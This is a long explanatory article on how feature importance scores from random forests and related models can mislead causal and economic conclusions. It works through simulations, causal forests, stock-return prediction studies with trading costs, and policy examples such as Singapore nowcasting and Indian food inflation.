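A mediator lies on the path from a cause to the outcome. For example, studying improves a student's knowledge, which improves the exam grade. If the data include a practice test from the day before, a forest splits on that test, and hours of study get a low importance score even though studying improved the grade. *FADO* (2026), which estimates causal effects with a neural network, includes a test case of this kind. X<sub>1</sub> affects X<sub>2</sub>, X<sub>2</sub> affects Y, and the true effect of X<sub>1</sub> is 1.08. A regression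 on both predictors gave X<sub>1</sub> a coefficient of zero, and its SHAP score was 0.08, compared with 0.60 for X<sub>2</sub>. The paper's own method came closer but still estimated only 0.56.

A consequence of the outcome is often its best predictor. Wet pavement in the morning predicts overnight rain better than the previous evening's humidity does, but wet pavement doesn't cause rain. Including a consequence among the predictors also lowers the scores of real causes, because it carries information about everything that affected the outcome, including causes that nobody measured.

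A collider is a common effect of two variables. For example, a car won't start if its battery is dead or its tank is empty. Suppose a forest predicts whether the battery is dead. The fuel level alone carries no information about the battery, but among cars that won't start, a full tank suggests a dead battery. If "won't start" is a predictor, the forest will therefore split on the fuel level after splitting on "won't start", which gives the fuel level a score even though it is unrelated to the battery. If the two variables really are related, the association that the collider creates can instead offset the real one and lower the score.

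*cc-Shapley* (2026) notes that scores based on one predictor at a time avoid this error. But they miss predictors that matter only in combination, so the paper argues that an analyst needs causal knowledge to interpret importance when there are several predictors.

### A simulation in which the true graph is known

In real data the graph is usually unknown, so Vowels (2022), in *Trying to Outrun Causality in Machine Learning*, simulated 10,000 observations from a graph of his own. It has eight predictors, and all the relationships are linear:

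- C and A are independent starting points
- K = A + noise
- X = C − 2A + noise
- F = 3X + noise
- D = −2X + noise
- G = D + noise
- Y = 2K − D + noise
- H = 0.5Y + noise

X, the predictor of interest, affects Y only through D, and raising X by one unit raises Y by 2. The table gives each predictor's correlation with Y and its total effect, found by multiplying the coefficients along the arrows.

| Predictor | Place in the graph | Effect on Y of a one-unit increase | Correlation with Y |
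|---|---|---|---|
| X | cause, acting through D | 2 | 0.92 |
| D | direct cause, mediator for X | −1 | −0.94 |
| K | direct cause | 2 | −0.59 |
| A | confounder, affects X and K | −2 | −0.60 |
| C | cause, acting through X | 2 | 0.76 |
| F | consequence of X | 0 | 0.91 |
| G | consequence of D | 0 | −0.93 |
| H | consequence of Y | 0 | 1.00 |

K raises Y but correlates negatively with it. This is because when A is high, K is high but X is low, and the low X lowers Y by more than the high K raises it.

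Vowels fitted a linear regression, a neural network and a random forest with scikit-learn's default settings. He then removed H, D and G one after another and recomputed the scores each time.

| Predictors in the model | Regression coefficients and the network's SHAP scores | Forest, impurity score | Forest, SHAP score |
|---|---|---|---|
| all eight | K, D and H stand out | almost everything goes to H | almost everything goes to H |
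| without H | K and D | C and D | C and D |
| without H and D | X and G | only G | G first |
| without H, D and G | X and K | no clear match with the graph | no clear match with the graph |

With all eight predictors, an analyst who relied on the forest would conclude that X is unimportant. The equations imply that H alone leaves about 0.6% of the variance of Y unexplained, the same as K and D together, while X alone leaves 15%. Every tree therefore splits on H first, and little variance remains for the other predictors to explain. Including H in the regression also halves the coefficients of K and D, in the original units, from their true values of 2 and −1 to 1 and −0.5.

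Vowels calls the forest's behaviour after H is removed completely unpredictable, but the graph probably explains it. When C is high, D tends to be low, and both go with a high Y. K also raises Y, but a high K tends to come with a high D, which lowers Y, so the two effects partly cancel. Splitting on C therefore gives a greedy tree a larger gain than splitting on K, although K is a direct cause of Y and C acts only through X and D.

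Once D is also removed, G replaces it, because G tracks Y slightly better than X does. Without G, the regression correctly estimates the effect of X as 2. The forest still has trouble, probably because F, which has no effect on Y, has a correlation of 0.99 with X and can replace X in the splits.

Vowels also tried a much simpler graph, in which eight independent predictors each affect Y with a coefficient of 1. All the methods gave these predictors nearly equal scores, as expected from Scornet's theorem on additive models.

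From these results, he concludes that importance scores cannot reliably show even which variables correlate with the outcome. His evidence comes from only one complicated graph and one forest setting. Scikit-learn's defaults make masking as strong as possible. Drawing fewer candidates at each split would have given X some credit, but it would also have given some to F and G, which have no effect on Y. The low score of X is also correct as a measure of what X adds to the other predictors, because X gives no further information about Y once D and K are known.

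### Testing the recommended alternatives

For exploratory work, Vowels recommends computing the mutual information between each predictor and Y separately. All the variables in his simulation are normally distributed, so mutual information ranks the predictors by the size of their correlations with Y: H, D, G, X, F, C, A, K. This method finds X, which the forest missed. But three of the top five predictors have no effect on Y, and K, a direct cause, comes last. The method would also miss both inputs of an exclusive-or function.

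His second recommendation is causal discovery, which infers the graph from patterns of independence. For instance, if A and C are independent of each other but both are associated with B, and no common cause is missing from the data, then A → B ← C is the only graph of these variables that fits. Perfect independence tests on the simulated variables would determine the direction of every arrow except the one between A and K.

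The PC algorithm, a standard method of this type, came close to the true graph but left some arrows without a direction and linked F to A instead of X. This run used 10,000 observations and a test suited to linear relationships. Vowels tried only one setting of the algorithm's false-positive rate, which he says strongly affects the arrows it finds. Causal discovery addresses the right question, but an analyst should treat its output as a draft to compare with what experts know.

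### From scores to claims about relationships

Vowels distinguishes practical uses of scores, such as checking which variables a credit model relies on, from scientific uses, in which researchers draw conclusions about the world. He admits to having drawn such conclusions, and cites relationship research as an example. Joel, Eastwick and colleagues (2020), in *Machine learning uncovers the most robust self-report predictors of relationship quality*, combined 43 data sets on 11,196 couples. They used random forests to predict how satisfied and committed people were, and measured how reliably each predictor contributed.

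The most reliable predictors about the relationship itself were how committed people thought their partner was, how much appreciation they felt, and their sexual satisfaction. Together, people's judgments about their relationship explained up to 45% of the variance in its quality at the start of the studies and up to 18% at the end. Nothing was good at predicting whose relationship would improve or deteriorate.

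Most of the paper is about prediction, but its abstract also makes a claim about mediation, that personality and the partner's experiences "exert their influence on relationship quality via" a person's own experience of the relationship. The evidence is that personality and the partner's answers added no predictive power once the model included the person's own judgments. Mediation would produce this pattern, but so would happy people rating their partners as more committed and appreciative. In that case, the judgments would be consequences of the outcome, and they would displace the other predictors as H did in the simulation.

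Joel and colleagues anticipated part of this problem. They removed trust, intimacy, love and passion from the predictors because these may measure relationship quality itself. A later study, *Predicting relationship quality with itself?* (Kim, Joel and colleagues, 2026), suggests the problem goes further. Participants answered 206 questionnaire items meant to measure 27 different aspects of a relationship, and a single general factor accounted for 73% of the variance the items shared. The statement "I know I'm valued and appreciated by my partner" was as closely tied to this factor as a statement about being very happy in the relationship.

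People apparently answer specific questions about their relationship largely from their overall feeling about it, although Kim and colleagues also consider general response bias as an explanation for this result. Either way, appreciation may predict relationship quality mainly because the two questionnaires measure much the same thing.

Researchers often defend this use of scores by saying that they only generate hypotheses for later studies to test. Joel and colleagues similarly hope that their results will guide future models of relationships. This defence works fairly well for false leads, which an experiment can expose, but less well for causes that the ranking misses, because nobody follows them up. A researcher who took a shortlist from the forest with all eight predictors would test H, find no effect, and never test X. Removing possible consequences of the outcome before fitting the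 model makes such misses less likely, but mediators can still lower the scores of causes.

### When a causal reading is defensible

An analyst can read a model causally if the causal graph is known well enough to justify the choice of predictors. The predictors must include all the confounders and exclude consequences of the outcome and other colliders. If the aim is to estimate a predictor's total effect, they must also exclude its mediators. Vowels points out that estimating one effect doesn't require the full graph, only a set of variables that blocks the non-causal paths. For X in his simulation, K is enough. A regression of Y on X alone gives a slope of 1.29, and adding K raises it to the true value of 2.

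The right set of predictors differs from one cause to another, so a single model rarely gives a causal ranking of all its predictors. In Vowels's last model, which leaves out H, D and G, the coefficient of X is correct. C also has a total effect of 2, but it acts only through X, so its coefficient there is zero. Reading every coefficient as a total effect would be wrong, even though the analyst chose the right predictors for X.

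One way around this is to fit a separate model for each variable, using only its direct causes as predictors. *A Step Towards Inherently Interpretable Causal Machine Learning Models For Decision Support* did this with XGBoost, and the model for energy then relied on its two real causes instead of personnel. The analyst has to supply the causal graph, and the approach depends on that graph being right.

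The assumption that no confounder is missing is the hardest to justify, and Donnelly and colleagues replace it with a weaker one. Suppose a hidden variable U affects Y. For each fixed value of U, the true prediction function depends only on the observed predictors. The analyst sets an upper limit on the error of these functions on the observed data. If the limit is correct, they all belong to the Rashomon set for that error. The range of importance across the set, with a margin for sampling error, gives an interval. The analyst must also state the most that a predictor's importance could differ between groups with different values of U, and widen the interval by that amount.

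Donnelly and colleagues tested the intervals on four data sets about criminal recidivism, college dropouts, loan repayment and wine quality. To know the true importance, they replaced the real outcomes with the output of two decision trees, and they hid which tree had produced each outcome. The intervals were meant to contain the true value at least 80% of the time, and they did at every sample size from 100 to 500,000. However, the researchers used the true values of the two quantities that an analyst would normally have to guess.

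The credit data described earlier cover 10,459 people and include an external risk estimate, a score that banks often buy from outside agencies. The best model had an accuracy of 71%. If the analyst allows for hidden variables that would lower the relevant functions' accuracy to 68%, the interval includes models that don't use the score at all. A moderate amount of hidden information could therefore make the score replaceable. The data lack income, for example. Even a narrow interval would not show a causal effect, because the method estimates how important a predictor would be for prediction if nothing were hidden, and a consequence of the outcome could still be important for prediction.

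### Causal forests ask what makes an effect vary

Causal forests estimate causal effects, but their importance scores measure how much a variable helps explain why a treatment works better for some people than for others. *ConfoundingSHAP* (2026) separates this from a variable's importance for predicting the outcome, for predicting who receives the treatment, and for confounding. If a drug lowers everyone's blood pressure by 10 points, age may be a strong predictor of blood pressure, but it has no importance for the drug's effect because the effect is the same for everyone.

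A causal forest estimates the effect of a treatment W, coded 1 for treated and 0 for untreated people. Ordinary forests first predict W and the outcome Y from the other variables, and the algorithm subtracts these predictions from the actual values. This step, called local centring, removes the influence of the measured confounders. The algorithm then grows trees on the centred data, choosing splits that separate people with different treatment effects. Each tree uses half of the data to choose the splits and the other half to estimate the effects.

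Finally, for a person with characteristics x, each observation i receives a weight α<sub>i</sub>(x), which is larger the more often it shares a leaf with x. The estimated effect is the weighted regression slope of Y on W:

$$\hat{\tau}(x) = \frac{\sum_i \alpha_i(x)\,(W_i - \bar{W}_\alpha)(Y_i - \bar{Y}_\alpha)}{\sum_i \alpha_i(x)\,(W_i - \bar{W}_\alpha)^2}$$

where the bars denote weighted averages. The estimate is causal only if the researchers assigned the treatment at random or measured every confounder. Nobody can observe the same person both with and without the treatment, so, as Rehill and Biddle (2023), in *Transparency Challenges in Policy Evaluation with Causal Machine Learning*, explain, there are no true effects on which to train or check the model. They find existing tools for explaining predictive models poorly suited to causal forests.

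The standard R package for causal forests, grf, scores predictors by how often the trees split on them and how near the top those splits are. *Variable importance for causal forests* (Bénard and Josse, 2023) tested this score on 3,000 simulated observations. The treatment effect depended on the positive values of X<sub>1</sub> and, less strongly, of X<sub>2</sub>. X<sub>1</sub> also influenced who received the treatment, so it was a confounder. X<sub>3</sub> and X<sub>4</sub> affected only the outcome. X<sub>5</sub> had no effect, but its correlation with X<sub>1</sub> was 0.9. The table compares the grf score with the paper's drop-and-refit method and with the true importance, which is the share of the variance in treatment effects that an analyst would lose without the predictor.

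| Predictor | True importance | Drop-and-refit | grf |
|---|---|---|---|
| X<sub>1</sub> | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.49 |
| X<sub>2</sub> | 0.26 | 0.23 | 0.10 |
| X<sub>3</sub> | 0 | 0.03 | 0.13 |
| X<sub>4</sub> | 0 | 0.04 | 0.12 |
| X<sub>5</sub> | 0 | 0.004 | 0.11 |

The grf score ranks X<sub>2</sub> below three predictors that don't change the treatment effect. X<sub>1</sub> has lower true importance than X<sub>2</sub> because X<sub>5</sub> could replace most of the information in X<sub>1</sub>.

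Refitting a causal forest without a confounder would normally bring the confounding back. Bénard and Josse avoid this by centring the outcome Y and the treatment W with all the predictors, and only then removing one. If the removed predictor is a confounder and the treatment effect also varies with it, the refitted forest needs a correction as well. In a simulation designed to make this problem severe, the true importance was 1, and the method gave 0.98 with the correction and 1.57 without it.

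Two newer proposals also score predictors by their splits, but use the differences in treatment effects at those splits. *Significance-First Splitting* (2026) averages the strength of the difference across a predictor's splits, since a few strong splits can matter more than many weak ones. *Splitting the Difference* (2026) uses the impurity score's formula but replaces each fall in impurity with the variation in treatment effects that the split reveals in validation data.

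Patinier and colleagues go beyond a single score by applying the Hoeffding decomposition to causal forests. The decomposition requires a model that averages its trees' predictions, but a causal forest combines the weights from all its trees before computing an effect. The researchers therefore estimate the effect separately in each tree and average the results. In a simulation with eight correlated predictors, the decomposition reproduced the forest's estimates almost perfectly, but the forest explained only about 40% of the variance in the true effects. The method also gives no measure of uncertainty, so Patinier and colleagues warn that small data sets can produce spurious findings.

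Both teams analysed a survey experiment on the wording of a question about government spending. When the question mentioned "welfare", 48% of respondents said the government spent too much, compared with 11% when it mentioned "assistance to the poor". In the decomposition, political views accounted for 52% of the variance in this effect and party identification for 23%. Under drop-and-refit, political views scored 0.18 and party identification 0.09, because each can partly replace the other. When Bénard and Josse removed both together, the score was 0.51.

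The researchers assigned the wording at random, so its effect on the answers is causal, but they did not assign political views. The score shows which respondents reacted differently to the wording, but doesn't show that changing someone's views would change their reaction. In data on 1,566 smokers, Bénard and Josse found that removing 1971 weight from the predictors lost 52% of the variance in the effect of quitting on later weight gain. They describe this as a strong causal effect of initial weight, but it shows only that the effect of quitting differs between lighter and heavier people. Testing whether initial weight is the reason would require treating weight as the cause under study and accounting for its own confounders, such as diet and illness.

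## Does a high score mean that the predictor matters economically?

Even a predictor that causes the outcome may matter little to someone making a decision. Its impurity score measures how much of the outcome's variance it explains in one data set, while its effect size is how much the outcome changes when the predictor changes by a realistic amount. Its value for a decision also depends on how many people the change reaches, what the change costs and what the outcome is worth to them. Two predictors can have equal scores but very different effects and values, and a predictor can rank first in a model that explains almost none of the variance.

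### Rare causes and common causes

A yes-or-no condition that affects a share q of people and changes the outcome by δ adds δ²q(1 − q) to the outcome's variance. The score therefore depends on both how common the condition is and the square of its effect. This squaring also exaggerated A's lead over B in Y = 3A + B.

Suppose a firm wants to reduce sick days, and two independent conditions cause them. One affects 1% of employees, who each miss 10 days a year because of it. The other affects half of the employees, who each miss 2 days. The rare condition adds 100 × 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.99 to the variance of sick days, and the common one adds 4 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 1.00, so with unlimited data their impurity scores are almost equal. The table compares the two conditions in a firm with 1,000 employees.

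| | Rare condition | Common condition |
|---|---|---|
| Employees affected | 10 | 500 |
| Days lost per affected employee | 10 | 2 |
| Contribution to the variance | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Total days lost | 100 | 1,000 |
| Net days gained by treating everyone affected, if treatment costs as much as 1 day per person | 90 | 500 |
| The same, if treatment costs as much as 3 days per person | 70 | −500 |

The firm loses ten times as many days to the common condition. Treating that condition gains the firm the most if treatment is cheap, but only the rare condition is worth treating if treatment is expensive. The scores are the same in both cases because they contain no information about costs.

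A condition also contributes less to the variance when nearly everyone has it. If 99% of employees had the common condition, the firm would lose almost twice as many days to it, but the condition's contribution to the variance would drop from 1.00 to 0.04. A cause that affects everyone equally has a score of zero. With a minimum leaf size of 20, the rare condition would also score zero, because a tree grown on these 1,000 employees could not split off the 10 who have it.

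Analysts who study rare events sometimes make those events more common in their data. Neupane and Griva (2025), in *An extreme Gradient Boosting (XGBoost) Trees approach to Detect and Identify Unlawful*, trained boosted trees to recognise unlawful insider trades, using 110 predictors and 3,984 transactions, half of them unlawful. The model classified 97% correctly, and they ranked the predictors by impurity and permutation scores. Balancing the sample gives the model enough unlawful trades to learn from, but the ranking then applies to a market where half of insider trades are unlawful, not one where such trades are rare.

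Balancing the sample can reverse a ranking. Suppose warning sign A appears in 90% of unlawful trades and 30% of lawful ones, while sign B appears in 50% of unlawful trades and 1% of lawful ones. In a balanced sample, a split on A lowers the Gini index by 0.19 and a split on B by 0.16, so A ranks first. If only one trade in 1,000 is unlawful, a split on B lowers the index about 13 times as much as a split on A. A regulator who followed up every trade with sign A would investigate 30% of the market. With sign B, the regulator would investigate about 10 trades in every 1,000, and roughly one in 20 of those would be unlawful.

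### First place in a weak model

Normalised scores don't measure how much of the variance a model explains, as the earlier example with added noise showed, so a predictor can rank first in a model that predicts almost nothing. A predictor with a score of 0.10 accounts for about 8% of the variance if the forest explains 80% of it, but about 0.03% if the forest explains 0.3%.

These products are only rough, because the scores describe the training data and the R-squared should come from new data. But they show why a ranking should appear with the out-of-sample R-squared. A predictor can matter economically even when the R-squared is low, because in some fields a tiny improvement in prediction is worth a lot of money.

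### Which signals predict stock returns?

Stock returns are a well-known example. Gu, Kelly and Xiu (2018) predicted the monthly returns of nearly 30,000 US-listed stocks between 1957 and 2016 in *Empirical Asset Pricing via Machine Learning*. Their 920 predictors were 94 characteristics of each stock (such as firm size and past returns), the products of these characteristics with eight economy-wide variables, and 74 industry indicators. They tested the models on the last 30 years and refitted them every year on the data available up to then.

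The out-of-sample R-squared was 0.33% for the random forest, 0.34% for the boosted trees, 0.40% for the best neural network, and 0.16% for a regression on three well-known characteristics. These figures compare each model with a forecast of zero. If the benchmark were the historical average return, which predicts individual stock returns less well than zero does, every model's R-squared would be about three percentage points higher.

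To translate R-squared into money, Gu and colleagues use a formula by John Campbell and Samuel Thompson. It is based on the Sharpe ratio, which is the average return above the risk-free rate divided by the standard deviation of returns. An investor who simply holds a portfolio with Sharpe ratio SR can raise it, by acting on forecasts with a given R², to

$$SR^* = \sqrt{\frac{SR^2 + R^2}{1 - R^2}}$$

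The S&P 500 index had a Sharpe ratio of 0.51 a year, or about 0.15 a month. The tree models predicted its monthly return with an R-squared of about 1.4%. The formula then gives a Sharpe ratio of 0.19 a month, or about 0.66 a year. Explaining 1.4% of the variance would thus raise the investor's reward per unit of risk by almost 30%.

For their main ranking, Gu and colleagues set all values of one predictor to zero in each model, kept the fitted model unchanged, and measured how much R-squared fell in the training data. They used this measure instead of the impurity score even for trees. They had converted each characteristic to ranks between −1 and 1, so zero is the median stock's value. They normalised the results to sum to one within each model.

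Gu and colleagues used the impurity score only in a second analysis, in place of a measure that requires derivatives and so does not work for trees. For the random forest, the impurity scores had a correlation of 0.98 with the scores from their main measure. The two probably matched so closely because the trees were shallow, with fewer than six leaves on average, and so had little opportunity to fit noise. Gu and colleagues also added five artificial characteristics unrelated to returns, which ranked near the bottom on the main measure.

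The previous month's return was the most important characteristic across all methods, because stocks that have just fallen tend to recover (short-term reversal). Firm size came second and the return over the past year third, followed by other measures of price trends, trading activity and volatility. The tree models' rankings differed somewhat from this list. For example, dividend yield ranked first for boosted trees and second for the random forest, but 32nd of 95 across all methods.

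In the penalised linear models, most of the importance went to reversal and momentum (the tendency of the past year's winners to keep rising). In the trees and neural networks, it was spread over many more characteristics. These characteristics overlap, so the wider spread does not show that returns have many separate causes. For example, size, trading volume and turnover all indicate how easy a stock is to trade, and trees can divide the importance among them in many ways.

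Gu and colleagues emphasise that the methods agree on the dominant signals. The methods largely agree on stock characteristics, but much less on the eight economy-wide variables. The table shows the percentage shares of importance for five of these variables.

| Economy-wide variable | Random forest | Boosted trees | Three-layer neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default spread (the extra yield on riskier corporate bonds) | 24.4 | 22.9 | 0.1 |
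| Term spread (long-term minus short-term interest rates) | 16.8 | 15.3 | 10.9 |
| Shares issued by companies | 13.0 | 13.8 | 20.2 |
| Treasury-bill rate | 12.0 | 19.5 | 17.8 |
| Book-to-market ratio of the whole market | 10.9 | 12.5 | 27.9 |

The default spread ranks first for both tree models but is almost irrelevant for the neural network, which predicts slightly better. Someone who studied only the forest might build a theory of returns around credit risk.

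Gu and colleagues argue that better forecasts and a list of the most informative predictors help economists study the mechanisms behind returns more reliably. Agreement between very different methods makes it less likely that a signal is an artefact of one algorithm. But the methods all use the same data, so the same confounders can mislead them. Gu and colleagues write that their measurements "do not tell us about economic mechanisms or equilibria", and that an economist has to build a hypothesised mechanism into the model.

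Their curves of predicted returns come closer to showing economic relevance than the ranks do, because they show how much, and in which direction, the predicted return moves when a predictor changes by a realistic amount. The neural network predicts that a firm's expected return rises by about 2.4 percentage points a year when its size falls from the median to the 20th percentile, and drops by about 3 points when its volatility rises from the median to the 80th percentile.

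Gu and colleagues also simulated trading on the forecasts. Each month they bought the tenth of stocks with the highest predicted returns and sold short the tenth with the lowest. Before trading costs, this earned 1.62% a month with the random forest's forecasts and 0.99% with the boosted trees'. The two models had almost the same R-squared, so accuracy is an imperfect guide to profit. Because the simulation evaluates whole models, it does not show which predictors produced the profit.

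Both strategies traded heavily, with monthly turnover of 134% for the forest and 144% for the boosted trees. A strategy based only on short-term reversal, the top-ranked signal, had turnover of 173%, compared with 23% for one based on firm size.

### Ranking signals by what they earn after costs

Jensen, Kelly and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning and the Implementable Efficient Frontier*, rank signals by their value to an investor who pays trading costs. They define a signal's economic feature importance as the utility that the investor loses without it. Utility is the return after trading costs minus a risk penalty of five times the variance of the returns. Their best strategy earned 19% a year above the risk-free rate after costs, with a standard deviation of 14%, so its utility is about 0.19 − 5 × 0.14², or 0.09.

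To measure the loss, they shuffle a signal's values among the stocks, choose the portfolio again with the same fitted model, and compare the utilities. Many signals are near-duplicates, so they group the signals into 13 themes, such as value (a low price relative to a firm's accounts) and quality, and shuffle each theme together. Correlated predictors need this kind of grouped scoring, which here uses utility instead of variance.

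Without trading costs, the most important themes were value, short-term reversal and low risk. For an investor with $10 billion who pays trading costs, they were quality, value and momentum, and short-term reversal mattered little because its signal is short-lived. A stock's reversal signal has a correlation of −0.04 with its own value a month later, so an investor who follows it has to replace much of the portfolio every month. The correlation is 0.94 for the book-to-market ratio, a value signal.

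Costs on this scale can wipe out a strategy. Jensen and colleagues also used their own forecasts to simulate Gu and colleagues' strategy of buying the tenth of stocks with the highest predicted returns and selling the tenth with the lowest. Before costs, the strategy had a Sharpe ratio of 1.10. After costs, the $10 billion investor lost more than the whole investment each year, because such large trades move prices.

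Jensen and colleagues used different rules for choosing the portfolio with and without costs, so part of the difference between the two rankings may come from the rules. Their model was a regression on randomly generated nonlinear transformations of the signals rather than a tree ensemble.

*From Economic Explanation to Performance Improvement in Machine-Learning Portfolios* (Liang, Zohren and Cucuringu, 2026) notes that gain in boosted trees measures a signal's relevance for fitting the model but doesn't show whether the signal helps the investor. Suppose a signal raises a portfolio's average daily return by 0.01% but makes the investor trade an extra 30% of the portfolio each day. At a cost of 0.05% of the amount traded, the extra trades cost 0.015% of the portfolio, so the signal loses money even though the trees may split on it often.

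Liang and colleagues estimate how much the Sharpe ratio after costs would change if the model gave slightly more weight to a signal. They applied this to XGBoost and a neural network that choose stock positions directly, with daily trading from 2006 to 2024. Some signals improved performance before costs but reduced it after costs. The estimates are noisy, and only about 10% were statistically significant at the 5% level, twice as many as chance alone would produce.

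They then tested the scores by increasing the weight of signals with positive past contributions and reducing the weight of those with negative ones, without refitting the models. With smoothed estimates from both models, this raised XGBoost's Sharpe ratio after costs from 0.62 to 0.76. Importance scores are rarely tested this way, where a wrong ranking would cost money.

Jo and Kim (2026), in *Rethinking Variable Importance in Machine Learning*, find that importance computed on the training data gives little reliable guidance about economic value. This criticism applies to Gu and colleagues' ranking. Jo and Kim also report that very small companies inflate the returns of such strategies, and that removing predictors with negative importance improves risk-adjusted returns. In Gu and colleagues' study, however, the smallest companies did not account for all of the predictability, because both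 tree models predicted returns better for the 1,000 largest firms than for all firms together.

The table compares the rankings.

| Study | What the score measures | Most important signals |
|---|---|---|
| Gu and colleagues | fall in training R-squared, all methods combined | short-term reversal, size, momentum |
| Jensen and colleagues, no trading costs | fall in utility | value, short-term reversal, low risk |
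| Jensen and colleagues, $10 billion investor | fall in utility after costs | quality, value, momentum |
| Jo and Kim | economic value in new data | liquidity and risk |

Scores based on economic value also disagree with each other. They come from different models and sets of stocks, and a signal's value depends on who is trading, so it may be relevant to one investor and not to another. In simulations by Jensen and colleagues, annual returns after costs were 22% for an investor with $1 billion and 19% for one with $10 billion, at the same risk. Wang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning Meets Markowitz*, similarly find that the best available combinations of risk and return depend on an investor's attitude to risk, constraints and trading costs.

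### Estimating Singapore's growth

Macroeconomists have much less data. Attolico (2025), in *Opening the Black Box*, estimates Singapore's current GDP growth before the official figure appears (nowcasting), using about 70 variables over 134 quarters, from 1990 to mid-2023. Penalised linear models, neural networks and methods that condense the predictors into a few components typically cut errors by 40% to 60% relative to standard benchmarks. Attolico also fitted a random forest and XGBoost but does not list them among the models with these gains, so an importance ranking from either would come from one of the less successful models.

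Each type of model in the thesis has its own importance measure, such as the impurity score for the forest and gain for XGBoost. Attolico computes confidence intervals for the scores by refitting the models on resampled blocks of consecutive quarters. The thesis also ranks the predictors separately for the periods before, during and after the COVID-19 pandemic, which shows whether a predictor mattered only in the crisis.

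Attolico concludes that changes in foreign trade or prices can cause large shifts in growth projections, and that this helps policymakers understand how shocks spread through the economy. The first claim is about the model's estimates, while the second is about the economy itself. Exports minus imports are part of GDP by definition, so trade data would help estimate growth even if trade policy had no effect on it. A predictor is useful to a nowcaster if it is published early and tracks GDP closely, but to a finance minister if the government can change it and growth responds.

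### Can a ranking set policy priorities?

Malhotra (2018), in *A hybrid econometric-machine learning approach for relative importance analysis*, argues that importance rankings can help governments set priorities, because policymakers without a numerical measure rely on ideology or other subjective judgments. The usual regression results do not provide such a measure, because the size of a coefficient depends on the predictor's units and a small p-value may only mean that the sample is large.

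The proposed method uses ordinary econometrics to find variables with a statistically significant relationship to the outcome, then fits a tree ensemble to those variables and ranks them by importance. Malhotra applied it to food price inflation in India, with seven variables that earlier studies had identified. Minimum support prices, at which the government buys crops from farmers, ranked first, followed by farm wages and the share of food spending that goes to protein-rich foods. World food prices ranked last. Malhotra concludes that support prices are the most important factor and that policy should reflect this.

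There are too few data to support this conclusion. The model fits 50,000 boosted trees to only about 25 annual observations, and Malhotra did not test it on new data. Its R-squared of 99.1% comes from the training data, so it may reflect a lot of fitted noise. Malhotra replies that overfitting is not an issue because the model is exploratory, not predictive. But a government that sets priorities by the ranking assumes it will hold next year, and noise in the ranking would mislead it. The impurity and permutation scores produced similar rankings, but they came from the same model and the same 25 years. Malhotra acknowledges that the method offers no way to judge whether small differences between scores are meaningful.

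The ranking also depends on how the variables affect each other. The commission that recommends support prices considers wages and the cost of fertiliser and other inputs, and Malhotra suggests that this may explain why support prices rank first. If so, part of their score reflects wages and input costs. A statistically significant relationship in the first step does not remove this problem, or confounding in general.

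Even a correct ranking of causes would not settle the policy question. A variable's score depends on how much it varied in those 25 years, so a policy that the government kept constant would score zero, even if changing it would have a large effect. The ranking also includes rainfall, which no government can control.

Malhotra bases the paper's recommendations on farmers' incomes and nutrition, which the scores do not measure. Farm wages share second place in the ranking, but Malhotra calls their rise a positive sign and advises against stopping it. In response to the growing demand for protein, Malhotra also recommends that the government offer farmers attractive prices for pulses, which would extend the top-ranked cause of inflation to more crops. These policies may be sensible, but the ranking could at most help in choosing which variables to study first.

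To choose between importance measures, Malhotra proposes a randomised trial with a control group and one treatment group for each variable. Each treatment group would receive a standardised change in its variable, and the best measure would be the one whose ranking of the variables came closest to the ranking by treatment effect. Such a trial would remove confounding where it can be run, but nobody can randomise rainfall or a national support price.

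Standardising the changes would also bring back the problem of rare conditions. In the sick-day example, a change of one standard deviation is 0.0995 for the rare condition and 0.5 for the common one. Multiplying these by the effects of 10 days and 2 days gives 0.995 days and 1 day. The trial would rank the two conditions as almost equal, just as the impurity score does, and the firm would still not know which one to treat.
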